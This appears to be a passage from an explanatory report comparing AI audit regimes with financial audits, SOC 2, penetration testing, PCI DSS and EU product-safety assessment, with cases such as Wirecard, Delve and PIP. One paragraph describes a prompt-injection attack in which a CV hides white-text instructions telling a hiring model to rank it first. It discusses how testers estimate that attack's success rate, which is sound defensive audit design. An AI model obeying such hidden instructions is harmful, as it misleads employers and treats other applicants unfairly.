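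A falling rate of inspection findings may reflect better auditing or more lenient inspections. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the improvement at 1 in 6,000, and raises the possibility that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The post calls this speculation about a confidential process, but the possibility is worth taking seriously because the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. There seems to be no comparable published rate for ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

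The House of Representatives voted in 2025 for a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and its fines halved to about $17.6 million. The PCAOB imposed more than 98% of those fines before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026).

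Accountants facing discipline have also sued, arguing that the PCAOB's funding, appointments and in-house hearings are unconstitutional. The Justice Department was still defending the PCAOB in December 2025. In June 2026, an appeals court decided only that one accountant could not sue anonymously, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

In the meantime, the PCAOB still has and uses its powers. Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work takes effect on 15 December 2026. In November the PCAOB reorganised its enforcement staff into five units.

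Financial auditors can also be sued. In an American share offering, investors can sue the auditor over a material error in the audited accounts, and the auditor must then show that it investigated reasonably. In ordinary trading, investors have a harder case to prove, because they must show that the auditor deceived them knowingly or recklessly. Someone who relied on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no claim under these laws, and usually has no contract with the certification body either.

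### The evidence that was missing at Wirecard

None of this guarantees that an auditor will do the obvious test. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of cash in its accounts, supposedly held by trustees in Asian banks, probably did not exist. EY had approved the accounts for about a decade.

The *Financial Times* reported that for more than three years EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly about the money Wirecard claimed to have there, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. When EY looked for the money in 2020, two Philippine banks said that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents bearing their names were false. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud by several parties. That may well be true, but asking a bank directly to confirm a balance is a test designed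 to detect such fraud. In 2023 the German audit supervisor fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies such as listed firms and banks.

Wirecard's trustee didn't hold the cash, although a trustee's statement looks like independent evidence because it comes from outside the company. An auditor who checked only Wirecard's process could still have found a trust agreement, a filing procedure and a complete set of statements.

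An AI auditor should likewise find out who outside the company has the facts. For hiring software, employers know which applicants they shortlisted, so the auditor could choose ten employers that use the software and ask each directly how many applicants it shortlisted in each age group. Some will not have recorded ages, and some will refuse on legal advice, but a few direct replies would be better evidence than more of the supplier's own test reports.

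### Carrying the model over to AI

Accountants can already give assurance on AI under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. A company makes a statement, such as "every release in 2026 had a shortlisting ratio of at least 0.90 on this test", and the accountant gathers evidence and gives limited or reasonable assurance on it. The accountant's report identifies the criteria and summarises the work, so a buyer learns much more from it than from a certificate. SOC 2 reports are a related American product.

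The usefulness of an assurance opinion depends on its criteria. ISAE 3000 requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, but the company can write them itself. If the company states only that it "has a process for testing models for bias", an opinion with reasonable assurance would be no more informative about the model than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by deriving criteria from a law. They all listed an affiliation with BABL AI, a company that carries out such audits, so they had practical experience and a commercial interest. Their "criterion audit" uses public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and a published result for each criterion. They chose to have auditors verify tests that the audited company has run rather than test the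 system directly, partly because verification costs less and partly because auditors who run the tests would end up judging their own work.

They applied it to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The criteria cover the analysis of differences between groups, who is accountable for bias, and the company's risk assessment, while the law explicitly requires only the analysis. But the main criteria require the company to disclose the ratios between groups without setting a minimum ratio, so a tool with a poor ratio could pass if the company had calculated it properly. The law requires the analysis to cover at least race, ethnicity and sex. An audit limited to those would miss the hiring company's problem with older applicants.

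The framework therefore uses the procedures of financial audits but lacks their measure of error. Lam and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, noting that experts disagree about how to compute fairness and that companies may shape the standards to suit themselves.

Two years later, Brundage and colleagues argued instead that auditors of the most capable models should have deep access to non-public information and be able to set the measures themselves, rather than just confirm the ones the company picked. They also proposed a body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise AI auditors. Letting auditors choose the measure would stop companies from picking a flattering one, but two auditors could then reach different results on the same model. Financial auditors avoid this because a separate body writes the accounting rules, but no body has yet written equivalent rules for the behaviour of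 AI models.

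## Comparison with information-security audits

Information security has audits of process, but specialists can also test results directly by attacking a system to see whether they get in, much as financial auditors can confirm a bank balance. A supplier of AI software may send a buyer an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and the summary of a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. A supplier that handles card payments may also have a PCI DSS assessment.

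| Check | What the assessor examines | What the reader receives | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certification | The information-security management system | A certificate of a page or two | The company has a working process for choosing and running security controls |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of controls on one date | A long report with an accountant's opinion | The controls would meet the criteria if people carried them out |
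| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation over a period, often 3 to 12 months | The same, plus each test and its result | The controls met the criteria during that period |
| Penetration test | A particular system, by attacking it | A list of flaws, or a summary | These testers found no serious flaw in the time they had |
| PCI DSS assessment | Systems that handle payment-card data | Usually a short attestation | The company met a fixed set of rules when assessed |

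### ISO/IEC 27001, the template for the AI certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the design of ISO/IEC 27001, which first appeared in 2005. Both use a statement of applicability and an Annex A of controls, which lists 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and 93 in the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. Audits for both standards follow a three-year cycle.

The client has the same freedom. Suppose the vendor of the hiring-software company's server software announces a critical flaw and releases a patch. Annex A requires the company to learn of such flaws, evaluate its exposure and take appropriate measures, but it sets no deadline for installing the patch. One certified company can give its engineers 30 days and another 90. A buyer can conclude from the certificates that both companies have a process for finding and treating security risks, but can't tell what deadline each one sets or how often its engineers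 miss it.

This design probably suits security better than AI. A company that loses its customers' data usually loses business and faces legal claims and repair costs, so its own risk assessment should identify much of the danger. But a rejected applicant may never learn that a model ranked them low because of their age, and the company may lose nothing. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 only partly makes up for this.

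### SOC 2 reports and their exceptions

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria for SOC 2 reports, which cover a supplier's controls over the systems and data its customers depend on. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice-president, stresses in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) that SOC 2 is not a certification and that it provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

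The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. A SOC 2 report normally covers security, and the client chooses whether to add the others.

A Type 1 report is useful for a young company that has just set up its controls, but it contains no evidence that staff kept using them. A Type 2 report covers operating effectiveness as well. Its longest part lists every control with the auditor's test and the result. For the hiring-software company, a few invented lines might read:

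| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers install critical patches within 30 days | Inspected the dates for 25 of 140 patches | Exception: two patches took 41 and 58 days |
| A manager approves each new access right | Inspected 25 of 60 requests | No exceptions |
| IT closes accounts within a day of staff leaving | Inspected all nine leavers | Exception: one account stayed open for 12 days |
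| Staff follow the incident plan | Inspected the incident register | No incidents, so the auditor could not test this |

A buyer can see from these four lines that two of 25 randomly selected patches, or 8%, were late. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The buyer can also ask which server went unpatched for 58 days, and whether the open account belonged to someone who could read applicants' files.

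An auditor who finds an exception qualifies the opinion only after deciding that the company did not meet the criterion. The company may still have met it, perhaps because another control caught the problem. A buyer who reads only the opinion can therefore miss exceptions that affect its own data. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor might record the same late patches as a minor nonconformity, but the buyer would see only the certificate.

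SOC 2 reports also have limits. The client writes the description of its system and chooses its controls. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that those controls need not address every "point of focus", the AICPA's more detailed guidance on each criterion. The report can leave out the controls of a subcontractor, such as a cloud host or the supplier of a language model. Its conclusions may also depend on customers running some controls themselves, such as removing their former staff from the system. Only specified parties who understand the service may use the report, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), so a buyer usually has to ask for it and sign a confidentiality agreement.

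### Penetration tests

A penetration tester agrees with the client on which systems to attack, for how long and with what access. The tester might log in to the hiring software as one employer, change a number in the web address, and open job applications sent to another employer. The report would describe the steps, rate the severity and suggest a fix. After the fix, the tester sends the same request again, and the server should refuse it.

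The evidence from a penetration test is hard to dispute, because the tester either opened the files or did not. It is also narrow, because a ten-day test of the website reveals little about the office network, and a new release the following week can introduce a flaw. Buyers should also check that they are getting a penetration test and not a vulnerability scan, in which a program checks the system for known flaws but nobody tries to combine them into an attack.

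A clean result depends on how good the testers were, and a single test gives no measure of that. Two independent teams can provide a rough one. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are the same, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both teams tend to miss the harder ones, so the number remaining is probably higher.

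### Fixed rules in PCI DSS

PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies created it and enforce it through contracts, so a shop that doesn't comply can face penalties or lose the right to take cards.

PCI DSS would require engineers to install a critical patch on the flawed server within a month of the patch's release, so the patches that took 41 and 58 days would break the rule. It also requires an outside scan every three months, and a penetration test every year and after significant changes. Under SOC 2, the company could have set its own limit of 60 days, and an auditor who considered that adequate would have had no exception to report.

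Fixed rules make two suppliers much easier to compare, but they fit some cases badly. A month is far too long if attackers are already using the flaw. A company may also do only the minimum. Version 4 of the standard offers a "customized approach", which lets a company meet the objective of most requirements with its own control if it analyses the risk and an assessor devises suitable tests. The standard covers only card data and the systems that affect its security, so the hiring company could follow every rule and still leave applicants' files open to anyone. Many smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire, so a buyer should ask who did the assessment.

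### The Delve case

Readers of an audit report depend on the assessor having done the work, no matter who writes the rules. In 2026, former customers of a company called Delve alleged that hundreds of SOC 2 reports contained conclusions that no auditor had reached independently.

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and similar audits, and advertised results in days. Its backers include Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation in July 2025 and said in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers.

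In December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed a few hundred Delve customers to say that a public Delve spreadsheet linked to their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive wrote to customers that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but that the fraud claims were false. The following March, DeepDelver (2026) published *Delve*, an analysis of the leaked files. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who says they worked for a Delve customer and investigated with people from other customers.

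#### What DeepDelver alleged

DeepDelver found the same distinctive sentence in 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. This alone is fairly weak evidence, because small software companies often have similar security and may use the same template to describe it.

The allegations about the auditor's part of the reports are more serious, because an auditor has to design the tests and reach the conclusions independently. According to DeepDelver, some drafts contained the tests, the results and the final opinion before the customer had supplied a description of its company or a signature. One draft for a company named only "g", apparently a trial entry, included an independent auditor's report.

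All 259 Type 2 reports had identical tests and results, according to DeepDelver. In each one, the auditor had been unable to test four controls because there had been no security incident, cyber incident, significant change of staff roles or departing customer. The same word was missing from the sentence about security incidents in every report. If each company independently had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95^259, or about one in 590,000.

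DeepDelver also alleged that over 99% of Delve's customers in the previous six months had gone through one of two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO/IEC 27001. Delve presented both firms as American, but DeepDelver traced them to India and accused them of signing whatever Delve wrote. An office in India is no evidence of a bad audit, and whether a licensed accountant did the work matters more. One draft report had a third firm, Accorian, on its cover but Accorp's licence number in the opinion.

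#### Delve's denial and the state of the evidence

Delve said that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). It described its materials as standard templates and said customers could choose their own auditors. WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, describes the later events in *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Y Combinator cut ties with Delve in early April. Delve's founders then posted a video apologising for "inconveniences", offering free re-audits, and accusing a "malicious actor" of buying Delve's service under false pretences and taking internal data.

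The point about templates needs an answer because the leaked files were mostly drafts. DeepDelver compared some of them with final reports that customers had published and found that the auditor had added only a digital signature. If that comparison is correct, it is the most damaging evidence. It doesn't prove what the auditors did before they signed, although it is hard to see how separate tests of 259 companies could produce the same wording. The accusation of data theft, even if true, would not explain the wording either.

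DeepDelver has reasons to blame Delve. The author admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when it gave a buyer false answers based on them. But the author published the files, so others can repeat the text comparison.

None of this is a legal finding. WeMoral reports that a class action naming Delve reached a federal court in California on 21 April 2026, but a complaint is also only an allegation. On 21 May, Chio (2026) wrote in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations remained unproven. None of these accounts reports a criminal charge, a judgment or a sanction by an accreditation body. The court's records may show later developments that matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on a report prepared through Delve.

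#### What the AICPA did

The AICPA's published guidance deals with the wider problem and does not name Delve. Accountants were already worried before DeepDelver's post. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy quoted Terry O'Brien of Schellman as saying that any five reports from some high-volume firms were "all exactly the same" apart from the logo.

The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (April 2026) describes how a software vendor can threaten an auditor's independence. The vendor may refer a large share of the auditor's clients, impose deadlines, or sell the audit as part of a package and set the audit's price. The auditor then has a reason to please the vendor as well as the client.

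In peer review, accountants inspect another firm's work. A May alert also warned reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal these problems, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If reviewers see signs of elevated risk, they may select several files, often about five, and compare them. Audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not conform to professional standards.

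Peer review would probably catch a firm that signs the same report for everyone, if the firm is enrolled. But AICPA requires a review only once every three years (*Peer Review Summary*, 2025), and a high-volume firm could sign thousands of reports in between. Pawlicki points out that unlicensed people who sign as accountants, and licensed ones who sign fraudulent reports without enrolling in peer review, violate state law, but somebody still has to notice and report them.

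The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. It is taking comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it proposed changes to the criteria for describing a client's system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Better criteria can help honest auditors, but they won't stop someone from signing a report without doing any tests.

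### Checks for a fabricated report

A buyer could have noticed most of the alleged problems without seeing the leak, using checks that take between a few minutes and a few hours.

1. Confirm the auditor. Look up the firm in the register of the state that licenses it, check that the licence number matches, and ask the firm whether it issued the report. This catches forgeries, but not a licensed firm that signs without testing.
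2. Ask how many SOC 2 reports the firm signs each year, and with how many staff. Five people working 220 days a year have 1,100 days between them. If they sign 500 reports, each gets 2.2 days, including the writing. The firm's latest peer-review result is also worth requesting.
3. Compare the test results with those in another report from the same firm. Large buyers often have several on file. Identical controls may be innocent, but identical results with the same missing word are not.
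4. Check that each result fits its control. In the leaked Type 2 reports, the control was that the company has cyber insurance, and the result was that no cyber incident had occurred. An auditor could have tested it by reading the insurance policy. DeepDelver also found a report whose description claimed all five SOC 2 categories, although the listed tests covered only security.
5. Put the dates in order. An auditor can't reach a conclusion about a six-month period before it ends, and should not have final results before seeing the client's evidence.
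6. Ask for some of the underlying records. IANS advises companies to check five to ten of their own published security claims at random, and a buyer can do the same with a supplier. DeepDelver's company reportedly lost deals when buyers asked for evidence such as a penetration-test report, because it had never had the test.
7. Work out what the price could pay for. DeepDelver's company paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a promised 200-hour penetration test. Even if the audits had cost nothing, that would be $30 an hour for the testers.

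A report with no exceptions also deserves a closer look. *SOC Reports* (2026), by the accounting firm AAFCPAs, notes that most organisations have some exceptions or some areas that the auditor could not test. A small company might have no exceptions in three months, so the lack of exceptions is a reason to ask questions, not to reject the report.

### What carries over to AI

Outsiders could examine the Delve reports because each one contained pages of tests and results. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would give them almost nothing to compare, which is a good reason to use the Type 2 report format for AI audits. An auditor could then state that they inspected eight of 40 model releases and that one lacked a safety sign-off. Accountants are already entering this area. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a joint AICPA certification for AI systems and agents.

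An ordinary SOC 2 report on an AI supplier is a poor substitute for an AI audit. For example, it may show that a supplier of hiring software protects applicants' files well, but not that its model ranks applicants fairly. The processing integrity category comes closest to addressing fairness because it covers accuracy, but the auditor judges accuracy against the supplier's own objectives.

Penetration testing suits some AI failures. For example, an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white background, telling the model to rank that CV first. Testers can try this and check whether the ranking changes. But a repair is harder to verify than for the web-address flaw, because a repaired server should refuse the same request every time, while a language model may ignore one wording of the instruction and follow another, or respond differently to the same wording.

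The tester therefore has to estimate how often the attack works. If it works in 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a tester who tries 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it work. An attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success.

Security testers also usually know what counts as a failure. For example, one employer must not read another's files, and neither employer is likely to dispute that. Employers and applicants have not agreed on how large a gap between age groups is acceptable, so repeating the age comparison cannot show whether the result is a failure until someone decides how large a gap is too large.

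A scheme like PCI DSS could still work for parts of the problem. It could set a minimum number of older applicants in the test data, require a retest within a fixed time after any change of model, and specify how long to keep the results. Limits on the model's behaviour would be much harder to agree on. The card companies all wanted less fraud and could enforce their rules by contract. Employers, applicants and software suppliers want different things from a hiring model, and the applicants usually have no contract with the supplier.

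## Comparison with product-safety assessment

A passer-by hurt by a badly built crane, like a job applicant ranked by a model, has no contract with the maker. Legislatures deal with this by setting requirements for the product itself and banning the sale of products that don't meet them.

### How a maker gets a product approved

For example, EU law requires FFP2 face masks, the kind many people wore during the covid pandemic, to protect the wearer. The European standard EN 149 sets numerical requirements for that protection. Among other things, the mask must stop at least 94% of test particles at a fixed rate of airflow.

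The mask maker first sends specimens and design documents to a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products before makers sell them. The notified body checks the design and tests the specimens in a laboratory. This is type testing, in which a few specimens represent every mask of that design. Specimens that let through 9% of the particles fail, however good the maker's procedures are.

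Passing the test does not guarantee that the factory will keep making the same mask, since the maker might switch to a cheaper filter a month later. The notified body must therefore also check production at least once a year, either by testing samples of finished masks or by auditing the factory's quality system. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the mask. The number beside the mark identifies the notified body that checks production.

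Once the masks are on sale, national authorities carry out market surveillance. They buy products from shops and websites, test them, and investigate accidents and complaints. They can order the maker to stop selling a product, withdraw it from shops, or recall it from the people who bought it.

As in the other regimes, the maker pays the assessor. But a public authority supervises each notified body and can restrict or withdraw its designation.

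### Testing the product or auditing the maker

EU legislators build these approval routes from a menu of procedures called modules, which a decision of 2008 sets out and labels with letters. Each product law specifies which modules a maker may use, alone or in combination. The main ones are:

| Module | What the notified body does | Outside evidence about the product |
|---|---|---|
| A, internal production control | Nothing | None |
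| B, type examination | Examines the design and usually tests a specimen | Strong for the specimen |
| C2, supervised checks | Tests samples from production at random intervals | Direct, but from few items |
| D, production quality assurance | Audits the system for production and final testing | Mostly indirect |
| F, product verification | Tests every item, or a random sample of each batch | Strong for the items made |
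| H, full quality assurance | Audits the system for design, production and testing | Mostly indirect |

A mask needs module B plus either module C2 or module D. Under module H, a manufacturer can sell a product without any outsider having tested a sample of it.

There are good reasons to let a notified body audit the quality system. Suppose a factory makes 10 million masks a year, and one batch of 50,000 has faulty filters. If the notified body tests 20 masks drawn at random from the year's output, it has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.995^20) of including at least one from the bad batch. A factory that tests every batch would almost certainly find the fault. The quality system also has a fixed target, because every mask must match the approved type. An auditor who finds a batch that stops only 91% of particles can object even if the staff followed every procedure. The hiring-software company's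 auditor has no comparable figure unless the company has set one.

The weakness is the familiar one that the maker runs the tests and keeps the records.

### Why a management-system mark may not go on a product

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certified client to put the certification body's mark on a product, its packaging or laboratory test reports, or to use the mark in any other way that people could take as showing that the product conforms. The packaging may state that the company has a certified management system, if the statement names the company, the standard and the certification body and doesn't imply that the product is certified. The sentence about labelling on Auditdata's certificate reflects this rule.

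Software has no packaging, so it is less clear when a badge counts as being on the product. An ISO/IEC 42001 badge on a login screen, or next to an applicant's score, is practically on the product and would lead many users to think that somebody had tested the model. The same badge on a page about how the company is run is much less likely to mislead. A supplier should also keep the badge off its bias-test reports, since the certification body did not run those tests.

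### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants in dozens of countries. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. PIP had chosen the full quality-assurance route for medical devices, which resembles module H. TÜV had to assess the quality system and, later, the design file, in which PIP named an approved medical-grade silicone gel. TÜV did not have to test finished implants routinely. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

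PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted telling staff to hide this from TÜV. They cleared the materials away before the auditors came, and the paperwork referred to the approved gel, so the auditors saw a plausible quality system. In March 2010 inspectors from the French regulator visited the factory, found the industrial silicone and stopped sales. By then about 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

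Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that PIP was not using the approved gel. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the Medical Devices Directive required of a notified body.

The EU Court ruled in February 2017, in case C-219/15, that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply with the requirements, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, and left it to national law whether patients can claim damages from a notified body that was at fault. In June 2017 the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim.

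The French courts took longer and disagreed with one another. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, quashed that ruling in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent. TÜV has always said that it did its work properly and that PIP deceived it.

PIP deceived TÜV, but a simple comparison of gel purchases with implant sales might have exposed the fraud. A maker that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show 5 tonnes of the approved gel, the other 25 tonnes came from somewhere else. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make this comparison and carry out unannounced audits. The medical-devices regulation of 2017 required unannounced audits at least once every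 five years, with tests on samples.

The EU Court was interpreting a medical-devices directive, so its ruling doesn't bind the certification bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. Their auditors can still check a company's reported figures against other records. If the hiring-software company reports 40 release tests on 2,000 applications each, the model must have processed at least 80,000 applications in testing. If the cloud provider's usage records show only 10,000, the company needs to explain the discrepancy.

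### How the EU AI Act combines system and product

The EU AI Act follows the product-safety model. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for each high-risk AI system, covering risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to have a quality management system. This must include written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents and assigning responsibility to managers.

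Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but its provider doesn't need a notified body. Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system against Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the requirements, and confirms that it developed and monitors the software as documented. It then signs the declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. This procedure is close to module A. A CE mark on hiring software therefore doesn't show that an outsider has examined it.

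Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation of each AI system. This resembles module H with an added examination of the design, which is roughly what PIP had. Beyond reviewing documents, the notified body can access the training and test data where it needs them and demand more evidence. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can access the trained model and its parameters. It also audits the quality management system periodically and may test the AI system again during those audits.

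The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the standards were late. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also simplified documentation duties for smaller companies. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the current dates for the high-risk rules.

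| Type of AI | Who assesses it before sale | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III | The provider, under Annex VI | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, including emotion recognition | A notified body under Annex VII, or the provider if it has applied harmonised standards for the system's requirements | 2 December 2027 |
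| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Nobody | Separate rules since 2 August 2025 |

As of December 2026, no provider has to complete either procedure yet. The third group no longer includes machinery because the Omnibus moved it to a part of the Act under which the sector's own law governs the AI inside a machine, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

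A system for recognising emotions may need assessment by a notified body, while one for ranking job applicants does not. This seems odd, since a bad ranking can deprive people of their livelihood, but sending every hiring, education and credit system to a notified body would be expensive for providers and might create long queues. The Act relies instead on market surveillance. National authorities can demand documents, order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the provider's duties. How well this works will depend on whether the authorities have staff who can test models.

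Internal control can still be worthwhile if the provider tests the system thoroughly. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) trialled self-certification on an emotion-recognition model from an art installation, using a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They rebuilt the model, found that its data contained too little information on race and age to assess fairness, and added better data. Technical tests then revealed further problems with the documentation, the test procedures and the consistency of the model's performance. A review of documents could have missed some of these problems. The improved model was more accurate and met the criteria they examined.

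Those criteria covered only two of the catalogue's six areas, fairness and reliability. Autischer and his co-authors also had no product to sell, so they lost nothing by failing their own model. A company with a launch date has a strong reason to stop testing once the results look good enough.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity

A provider can choose how to show that its system meets the Act, but if it follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law firm CMS notes that the presumption is rebuttable. Authorities can still ask questions, but the burden of proof shifts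 in the provider's favour.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, states that the presumption of conformity depends on publication of a standard's reference in the Official Journal and benefits AI systems developed in accordance with that standard. ISO/IEC 42001 meets neither condition. The Official Journal does not list it for the AI Act, and its adoption as a European standard did not change this because publication is a separate step. Its requirements are also for an organisation, and Autischer and his co-authors contrast it with a technical specification for individual AI systems.

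ISO/IEC 42001 would let the hiring company accept a threshold of 80%. The AI Act requires the company to protect health, safety and fundamental rights even if its managers are comfortable with the risk, and an authority can disagree with the company about whether 80% is good enough. A presumption of conformity based on ISO/IEC 42001 would in effect let providers set their own legal limits.

A certified company can reuse most of its procedures and records under Article 17, but it should not tell customers that the certificate makes its product compliant.

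### What EN 18286 adds

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have written a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, they adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and were still developing the other harmonised standards as of October 2026.

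CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public draft of October 2025, differs from the final text but shows the approach clearly. It adapts several clauses from ISO/IEC 42001, including those on top management's duties and on nonconformities. But its purpose is different, because quality in the draft means compliance with the AI Act, whereas in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes what customers expect.

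| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? | The organisation's own AI policy and objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
| What is in scope? | The part of the organisation the client proposes | A defined set of AI systems |
| What is a risk? | Something that affects the organisation's objectives, with harm to others in a separate impact assessment | The probability and severity of harm to people, property or the environment |
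| What happens after release? | Monitoring that the organisation designs | Monitoring and incident reports that meet the Act's rules |
| What is the legal effect? | None under the AI Act | Once in the Official Journal, a presumption for the matching parts of the Act |

The draft also requires a strategy for regulatory compliance, which has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001. The provider must list the requirements that apply to its systems and choose how to meet each one. If it uses its own method because no harmonised standard covers a requirement, it must justify the method and provide objective evidence that the system meets the requirement. The hiring company would need results that show how the model treats older applicants and a reason for considering those results acceptable, not just a record that somebody approved the age comparison.

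EN 18286 is still a standard for a management system. The draft's table of legal coverage lists Article 17, along with the duty to monitor systems after sale and one sentence on technical documentation, but not the articles on data, human oversight or accuracy. It covers risk management only as part of the quality system, and only if the provider's risk management separately complies with Article 9. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore claim the presumption of conformity for its quality management, but it must prove by other means that its model is accurate enough. Other drafts are meant to fill these gaps, including prEN 18283 on bias and prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness.

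Under the EU AI Act, a biometric provider may assess its own system through internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Those standards don't yet exist, so if the rules applied today, the provider would have to go to a notified body.

Buyers may soon encounter suppliers with EN 18286 certificates. These are more relevant to the AI Act than ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but neither is a test of the model. The presumption of conformity comes from following the standard, not from holding a certificate, so buyers should ask which systems the quality management system covers and what evidence supports the claims about each one.

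There is also some dispute about how openly the standards bodies work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. Transparency matters more for AI than for masks because a committee that writes rules on bias may be deciding how much unequal treatment a provider can defend, while the choice of a mask's filtration rate is mostly a technical question.

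### How far the comparison with products holds

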